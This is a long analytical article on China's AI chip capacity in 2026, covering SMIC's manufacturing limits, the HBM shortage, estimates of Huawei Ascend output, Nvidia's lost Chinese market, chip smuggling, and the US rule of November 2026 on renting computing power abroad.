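Lithography machines print a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. Since SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, it uses deep ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres instead of 13.5. A single exposure with this light can't print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart, and a chip of the "7-nanometre" generation (the name doesn't refer to an actual measurement) needs lines about 40 nanometres apart. SMIC therefore splits the pattern across several passes, each filling gaps left by the previous one.

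TSMC used this method to make its own first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. But each extra pass requires more coating, exposing, etching and cleaning, and the new lines have to land within a few nanometres of the old ones. If, hypothetically, repeated patterning added 200 steps and each step ruined one die in a thousand, the manufacturer would lose 18% of its dies.

Large dies suffer most. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the chance that a die escapes them all is

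Y = e^(−A × D),

where A is the die's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. Y is the yield, the share of dies that work. Epoch AI uses an example in which 70% of Huawei's phone chips, with an area of 137 square millimetres, work. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same density, the yield would be 35% for a 400-square-millimetre die, 18% for one of 665 and 12% for one of 800. The 70% is an assumption, but the calculation explains why Huawei would accept a weaker chip to get smaller dies.

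In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC had shipped a 7-nanometre chip for mining bitcoin, a small and simple product. A year later SMIC was making the main processor for a Huawei phone. SMIC's best process in mass production now fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the 5-nanometre class before 2030, and expects Chinese extreme ultraviolet lithography machines only after that.

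SMIC is also slower than TSMC. It takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with around three months for similar technology at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. SMIC's engineers therefore wait longer to find out whether a process change has worked, which probably slows improvements in yield.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, should make several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The Decoder reported that Huawei is expanding its own factories and has launched a toolmaking business called SiCarrier.

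### High-bandwidth memory

China made no HBM in 2022. Its largest memory company, CXMT, made ordinary memory chips, and Huawei used HBM from South Korea. HBM is hard to make because vertical wires have to connect eight or more thin memory dies, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack.

The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had anticipated this and bought about 13 million stacks by then. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT is trying to fill the gap. It was devoting about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that this will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

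Progress is hard to judge from outside. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM, and Tom's Hardware named CXMT as its partner. But Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei's HBM had no named supplier. Two days later, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported on a design with twice the data-pin density of the South Korean chips now in mass production, though disclosing a design is much easier than making millions of stacks.

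Huawei has partly worked around the shortage by making two versions of the Ascend 950. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little reading from memory. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip must read the model's parameters again. The 950PR is designed for the first step and probably uses cheaper memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT is designed for the second and uses the scarce HBM.

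The memory shortage has raised the prices of Chinese AI chips. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Its competitor Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reported that Huawei has told some clients to find their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

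These prices weaken one argument for Huawei's chips, that they offer good value. Epoch AI assumed that the 950DT cost about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 $40,000, which made them equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, the 950DT offers only about half as much bandwidth per dollar.

Better chips could also worsen the shortage. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT, with 288 gigabytes of memory, in early 2027, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is three times the memory of the smaller version of the 950DT, so a given supply of HBM would be enough for only a third as many chips.

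### Packaging

Packaging means joining the dies and memory stacks into a finished chip. By 2022, Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian had decades of experience with it, because foreign chip companies outsourced the work to them. But an AI chip needs an unusually dense layer of wiring under the dies, and TSMC dominated that kind of packaging.

By 2026 Chinese suppliers can package AI chips in large numbers, though not easily. Joining the 910C's two dies proved difficult and contributed to shortages, according to a press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki. Huawei wants the Ascend 970, planned for 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950. SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and one defective part can ruin a whole package.

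Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processor dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. It has started with a phone chip and expects to use the method in an Ascend chip in 2030. Export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding two layers, which probably made the idea more attractive. Nvidia will reportedly stack its own, much denser dies in 2028.

### Software and clusters

Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software layer. Huawei released its own equivalent, CANN, in 2018, and researchers in Shenzhen used it in 2021, before the controls, to train a large Chinese language model on 2,048 Ascend 910s. CANN is still years behind CUDA. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

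Exclusion probably helps Huawei most directly in software. Nvidia's CUDA is good partly because demanding customers have spent years finding its faults. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips now do the same for CANN, Huawei's equivalent, and Huawei has made much of the code public so that they can fix problems themselves. The 950 also includes hardware that supports CUDA's style of programming.

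During training, chips constantly exchange results, so fast links between them can partly make up for slow chips. Huawei was already building clusters with such links before 2022, and it now competes best in this area. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips so that all can communicate at full speed at once, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, will connect 8,192.

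On paper a SuperPoD can do about 17 times as many 4-bit operations as a rack of 72 B300s, although it needs 114 times as many chips. In practice the advantage will be smaller. Huawei can't give thousands of chips full-speed links to each other, so it arranges them in racks of 64 and groups of 1,024. Data going between distant chips shares connections that may be congested, so engineers must organize the work to keep most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

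### An estimate of annual output

These pieces make it possible to estimate how many Ascend 950s China can make in a year. The estimate is the smaller of the number of chips the factories can supply and the number the available memory can support.

Wafer estimates vary widely. In February 2026 China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better, according to sources quoted in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity alone at 60,000 a month for 2026 and called that conservative. Ascend chips share production lines with phone processors and other AI chips, and Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon wants to make 500,000 AI chips this year. A cautious starting point is to assume that Ascend gets half of 20,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year.

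A standard wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 35%, 50 of them work, so the factories supply 6 million good dies a year. Each has a TPP of 4,000, for a total of 24 billion, equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. Each chip uses two dies, so this is enough for 3 million chips. If packaging ruins one in five, as Epoch AI assumes, 2.4 million remain, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s.

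Huawei can't get enough memory to make that many. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can get memory for about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026: 750,000 with the cheaper kind of memory, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. This caps output at the equivalent of about 540,000 H100s.

| Wafers a month for Ascend | Yield | Chips the factories could supply | Chips the memory allows | Output in H100-equivalents |
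|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 35% | 0.72 million | 1.07 million | 360,000 |
| 3,000 | 70% | 1.44 million | 1.07 million | 540,000 |
| 10,000 | 35% | 2.4 million | 1.07 million | 540,000 |
| 10,000 | 70% | 4.8 million | 1.07 million | 540,000 |

Doubling the die yield doubles the supply of good dies, but at 10,000 wafers a month it does not increase the number of finished chips. It would do so only if Huawei were getting fewer than about 4,500 wafers a month. Doubling the yield of Chinese HBM would immediately allow for another 240,000 chips.

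Huawei can also build about 430,000 of the older 910Cs from its HBM stockpile and the HBM it smuggled in 2025. This brings the total to 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026. This doesn't independently confirm the estimate, since the memory figures also come from Epoch AI. If Downing is right that Chinese HBM had not reached volume production by late November, the total may be too high. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make 240,000 chips, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s.

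Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, and Huawei's output is less than 4% of that. Epoch AI doubts that the gap will close this decade. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. A rougher and deliberately optimistic scenario puts Huawei's output at 12 to 18 million in 2030. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but it would be making more than half of what Nvidia will ship in 2026, and a country can do a great deal with that much computing power even if others have more.

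### How Nvidia lost the Chinese market

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. The advisory firm Hutong Research estimated Nvidia's 2025 share at 55%, while the brokerage Bernstein put it at about 40%, roughly level with Huawei's. The two firms may have used different measures of market share, such as chips, revenue or computing power. In a forecast that ABC News reported in June 2026, Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to around 8% that year and Huawei's to reach about 50%.

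Governments caused much of this decline. After the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400, or 15% of the H100's, but very fast memory. Nvidia sold about a million H20s there in 2024, according to the SemiWiki report. Their combined TPP equalled that of only about 150,000 H100s, much less than that of Huawei's output in 2026.

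In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, in effect banning the sales, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration changed its mind, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was resisting the sales. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip, which Nvidia denied building, and officials discouraged companies from buying it.

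The same thing happened with the H200, a much better chip with the same TPP as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia was to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

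In July, the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing was issuing import permits case by case. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Many were to go to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

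By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to be imported, two people familiar with the matter said in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Together they have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make this year.

That number may be too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At a plausible price of $25,000 each, that would be fewer than 100,000 chips, and few had arrived before July. Nvidia may not have recorded the rest as sales yet, or the sources may have overestimated.

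On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had included none in its forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang, who had lobbied hard for the sales, had resigned the week before, and he returned on 23 November. Nvidia had also just set up a board committee on national security. Both governments were applying pressure, and it is hard to say which influenced the decision more.

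### Why a state might refuse chips it is offered

The refusal of the H200 came from the government, even though Chinese companies wanted the chip. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that export rules still allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

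The government has more reason than a single company to favor Chinese chips. A developer that moves to Ascend chips has to do all the work of rewriting its software and put up with the chips' faults, while much of the benefit goes to later users of CANN. SMIC and CXMT improve their yields by making large numbers of chips, which they can do only if someone buys the early, worse ones. Left to themselves, most companies would buy Nvidia chips and wait for others to get the Chinese ones working.

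Beijing also had reason to doubt that the supply would last. Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, and a new president or another dispute could end sales of the H200. A state that expects to be cut off does better to start building its own chips while it can still buy foreign ones. It also has reason to worry that foreign chips may contain hidden controls, and that accepting a concession too eagerly will make the concession look valuable.

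Beijing has rationed Nvidia's chips rather than banning them outright. In July, officials told companies that they could get limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese processors for running the models, AsiaOne reported, citing The Information. This division is sensible because Chinese chips and software are weakest at training. Beijing may also see the chips in Hong Kong as a reserve it can let in if the shortage gets bad enough, though no official has said so.

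The episode shows that the price Chinese companies will pay for a chip is a poor guide to American leverage over China. The companies valued access highly, but the government decides what to concede, and it seems to have valued access less and a domestic industry more. American officials had expected the offer to keep China dependent, but by 2026 Beijing was willing to forgo a large amount of computing power to avoid that dependence.

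### The shortage in late 2026

The policy has left Chinese developers short of chips. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes a Maybank analyst who says that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. The shortage worsened in November, when new American rules threatened the overseas data centres that provide roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power.

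The utilization figure for SMIC covers the whole company, and most of what SMIC makes is less advanced. *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the company's own third-quarter figure as 97.3%. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the unexpectedly fast growth to AI-related products such as specialty memory and controller chips. Full factories are therefore compatible with the estimate above, in which Huawei runs out of memory before processor dies.

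The Maybank analyst thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba will cope best with the shortage, because they invested early in their own hardware and data centres in China. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax are more exposed, since they may have to rent computing power from the companies they compete with.

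## From 2023: smuggled chips and rented computing power

Chinese developers have always relied partly on foreign chips. Smugglers have brought them chips that Nvidia may not sell to China, and the developers have rented many more in data centres abroad, which American law allowed until November 2026. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to count every chip and estimates that these two routes supplied about half of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies in early 2026.

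### How many chips smugglers brought in

In most publicly known cases, a company in a third country bought the chips in its own name and sent them on to China under false paperwork. Nobody publishes records of these onward shipments, so researchers use the known cases to estimate how many others went unnoticed.

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the best-known early estimate of chip smuggling. Its median for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000, according to ChinaTalk.

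CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a researcher gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values. A computer then picks a random value from each range and calculates the total, many thousands of times. The estimate is only as reliable as those ranges. As a hypothetical example, if the known cases add up to 40,000 chips, the true total is 80,000 if investigators and journalists discover half of all smuggling, but 800,000 if they discover a twentieth.

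ChinaTalk ran a similar simulation for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a range of 176,000 to 565,000. It expected more smuggling than in 2024 because Nvidia's newer B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, and because Washington's ban on the H20 left Chinese buyers looking for alternatives. The median was 240,000 before news of one large case, involving the American server maker Supermicro, raised it by 30%.

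Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000, which presumably explains the lower bound. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, apparently excluding what Chinese companies rent abroad.

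ChinaTalk's total for smuggling is lower but well within Epoch AI's range. It forms one part of the newsletter's overall count:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents (median or best estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
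| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range in the last row adds up the low ends of the other four ranges, and separately the high ends. That is correct only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction, so the range for the total should probably be somewhat narrower.

Two rough checks gave figures close to these estimates. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need for the models they train and run. It also arrived at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, though ChinaTalk said this involved a lot of guesswork. A reader of the first article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 delivers about one petaflop, or a million billion operations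 a second, in 16-bit arithmetic. If the speech used that measure, China had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s at home, compared with a total of 1.8 million in the first three rows of the table.

Smuggling therefore supplied computing power on about the same scale as Huawei, whose Ascend 910B and 910C chips come to some 700,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's figures. Loosely drawn rules also let China buy a great deal of computing power legally. For a year after October 2022, Nvidia could sell China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links to other chips. Chinese companies bought the equivalent of about 155,000 H100s this way, more than CNAS's median estimate for smuggling in all of 2024.

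Prices are another sign of how well the controls work. In the autumn of 2025, the unofficial price of H200 servers in mainland China was close to what buyers in other countries paid, so smuggling was apparently easy enough to add little to the cost. The unofficial price has since tripled and the chips have become much harder to get, although the memory shortage has pushed up prices everywhere.

A smuggled chip is also worth less than a legal one because Nvidia will not service it. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well Chinese engineers can keep large clusters of these chips running without Nvidia's help.

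### What courts have established

Epoch AI's lower bound rests partly on indictments and journalism, neither of which is a court finding. Defendants have admitted to far smaller amounts.

One of the firmest cases involves Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in October 2025, along with his company, Hao Global, to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court documents, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, and falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. He faced up to ten years in prison. At $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. The Justice Department announced the pleas on 8 December 2025, the same day that President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China.

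In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people over chip exports through Malaysia and Thailand. They said that 400 A100s had reached China and that agents had stopped later shipments of better chips. The Supermicro case is much larger. ChinaTalk describes it as a plot by executives to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but when the newsletter wrote, this was an allegation by prosecutors that no jury had heard. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 65,000 to 87,000 chips. An acquittal would remove one of the main reasons for the higher estimate for 2025.

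In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors also charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers worth about $390 million would end up. Singapore does not directly enforce other countries' export rules, so the alleged crime was lying to the suppliers, regardless of where the servers went.

The suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, are further from being proven. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, wrote that American officials suspect it of passing chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cited reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Large purchases by a Singaporean company were not in themselves illegal, but a company with a Chinese parent would have needed a licence. The case therefore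 depends on where the chips went and who really controlled Megaspeed. At $40,000 each, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, so the answers could change any of the estimates above.

### Checking where a chip is

One proposed remedy is for chips to prove where they are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location. A common suggestion is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is

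d = 300 × t / 2,

where t is the time for the round trip in milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Even the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because network traffic may have caused the delay. The method can clear a chip of suspicion, but otherwise it only gives inspectors a reason to visit. That would still help, as BIS had a single export control officer for the whole of South-east Asia and Australasia in 2025.

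In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators check the location of their chips. Compulsory checks would be risky for the club because Beijing had already accused Nvidia of building back doors into the H20. A legal requirement for chips to report to an American company would make that accusation more believable to customers anywhere. Some buyers evidently mind less, since G42 in Abu Dhabi offered this kind of monitoring itself.

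Location checks would also have done nothing about rented computing power, the larger of the two routes, because a chip in Malaysia stays at its declared location when a company in Beijing rents it.

### Why renting abroad was lawful

Before anyone had trained a large language model, BIS took the position that an export happens when hardware or code leaves the country. A customer who sends data to a data centre in another country and gets results back receives neither. BIS set out this view in a 2009 opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

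As a result, the rules treated buying chips differently from renting them. From October 2023, a seller needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, therefore could not buy 10,000 Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia unless the seller had a licence, but it could rent the same chips there from a Malaysian or American company.

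The law on these rentals was not entirely settled. BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying computing power to train models for weapons or military intelligence could require a licence. A year later it issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Beijing protested, but lawyers saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in May that the rentals were neither secret nor illegal at the time. BIS has since taken a stricter view in its rule of November 2026, which makes assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Some providers may therefore have to defend business they thought was legal.

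The Biden administration's Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, and Congress had considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring rentals under export-control law. Nobody outside the industry could measure the trade. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say.

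### Where the data centres stood

Most of the known sites are in South-east Asia. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised by TechSpot. The newspaper's sources said a steady shift abroad began in April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20. The largest unknown in ChinaTalk's count is a cluster that the American company Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Other sites were further away. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 a chip.

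The largest US cloud companies have invested more than $21 billion across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing power under contracts of five to seven years. The length of these contracts suggests that the customers did not expect Washington to act soon, or at least thought the risk worth taking. Carnegie also found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

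Hutong Research, cited by Kok and colleagues, estimates that foreign data centres supplied roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power in late 2026. ChinaTalk's figures from earlier in the year imply 36%, which is close given how uncertain the data are. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this foreign computing power to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported the projection on 26 October, three weeks before the new American rule, so it describes growth without the rule. The projected increase of 1.8 million is about twice the computing power of all the AI chips that Huawei will make in 2026.

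How useful these chips are to China is disputed. ChinaTalk thought that the delay in sending signals over long distances would probably prevent Chinese companies from using them for large-scale training, but this is doubtful, because during training the chips exchange results mainly with each other, inside one building or campus, and their distance from the engineer giving instructions hardly matters. The reports on Alibaba and ByteDance also describe training. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader of ChinaTalk pointed out, since a company may have to leave its users' data out of any model it trains in Johor.

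### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. It issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they knew of no precedent for this. The Commerce Department was under pressure, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), described it as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

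The remote-access provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, attaches a condition to the chips rather than treating their rental as an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip or server, sends it on from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre serving certain customers on a large scale. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a state under an American arms embargo, which includes China. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking.

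The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the provision to data centres "wherever located", although some early coverage, including Johnson's, gave the impression that it concerned only those in embargoed countries. A separate part of the rule requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, regardless of who the data centre's customers are.

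A data centre serves these customers on a large scale if it gives them access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or about 300 B200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan exceed it some fifty times over.

This is a small cluster by 2026 standards, but it could in principle repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the run took 2.79 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, and 760 chips provide 18,240 hours a day. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power without a licence to train a model as good as those of two years ago, or to do a good deal of research, but not to train a model near the frontier.

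Work could be spread over many sites, each below the threshold, so BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might count them together, and whether to keep the chips that serve Chinese customers apart from the rest. The firm also suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up before the 19 January 2027 deadline.

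The provision also applies after a chip's first sale. If a Malaysian operator bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the permitted amount to ByteDance, that change of use requires a licence, even though no chip has moved. An operator also cannot avoid the requirement by building the American chips into foreign equipment, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content does not apply.

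Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's start, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". For an operator that needs a new generation of chips every year or two, losing access to Nvidia would probably hurt more than a fine.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social network or the next product in an online shop, because it does not think they pose a comparable threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large recommender systems. An inspector may have trouble telling from outside whether chips are running a recommender system or training a language model, since the same chips can do both and switch between them within a day.

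BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. The Commerce Department says it may also act against governments that tolerate evasion, through import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system.

The rules may still leave a gap for computing power inside the United States. The licence requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad, and the rule's summary refers to overseas data centres, so it is not clear that a Chinese company renting a chip in Virginia would trigger it. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, some 9 million were available for anyone to rent. If Chinese customers rented a tenth of those 9 million, that would nearly match ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power they rent abroad.

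### The first effects

Some suppliers had become cautious before the rule appeared. In early November, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The companies warned that this would hurt their business.

Kok and colleagues collected the first reactions to the rule. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access to computing power could slow development of a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres.

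Bankers also paused work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. At $40,000 each, the loan would have paid for about 12,000 chips. An analyst at Maybank said that at least two of the companies that build servers around Nvidia's chips had suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia. He expected Chinese developers to release new models significantly more slowly in the coming months.

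These are early signs, and section 744.24 is not the only possible cause. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours, which also affects customers with no Chinese business, may have contributed as much to the suspended deliveries. Tencent and Alibaba were telling investors what might happen, and they had reason to warn of delays because investors would later judge them on what they said. The paused loan is stronger evidence because the lenders had their own money at stake, but the deal could revive if BIS grants a licence.

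### A closed loophole or a gift to Huawei

American officials present the rule as closing a loophole, and BIS says it is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. The argument for this is strong, because a control that keeps a chip out of Shanghai but lets a Shanghai company use it remotely in Johor denies China little more than physical possession and some convenience. Rented chips also weakened American leverage by improving China's outside option, and American companies were supplying much of that option. If BIS refuses most licences, Chinese companies could lose up to 30% of their present computing power and most of the growth they had planned for 2027.

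The opposing argument is that renting kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A team that trains its models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia writes its software for CUDA, pays American suppliers, and has no reason to spend months finding the faults in Huawei's system. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule was meant to lock other countries into American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. Chinese companies renting computing power were arguably more locked in than anyone, since their providers could cut them off within hours. The threat of a cutoff gave Washington the most leverage while it went unused. Analysts told Kok and colleagues that home-grown chips, once a back-up plan for Chinese companies, are now likely to become a priority. The economist Tan Kong Yam concluded that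 China cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American business leaders.

The two effects will probably be felt at different times. Huawei already sells everything it can make and lacks the memory to make much more, so it cannot replace the lost computing power in 2027, however many customers it gains. For the next year or so, the rule should mainly leave Chinese developers with less computing power. Huawei's software could improve first, since engineers who would have worked in Johor can start improving its tools now. Its chip output would grow only as Chinese memory production grows, from about 2028.

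Smuggling may grow sooner. ChinaTalk expected the 2025 H20 ban to push buyers towards smuggled chips, and a company that loses access to rented chips in February 2027 will have the same incentive.

Washington could also use the rule to bargain, because BIS can now grant licences for rentals that previously needed no permission. The timing encouraged suspicion that it would, since the rule came out as President Trump set off for a meeting with President Xi in Shenzhen. Reuters noted that Trump often makes threats over technology before such meetings. Beijing offered no concessions in public. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the restrictions.

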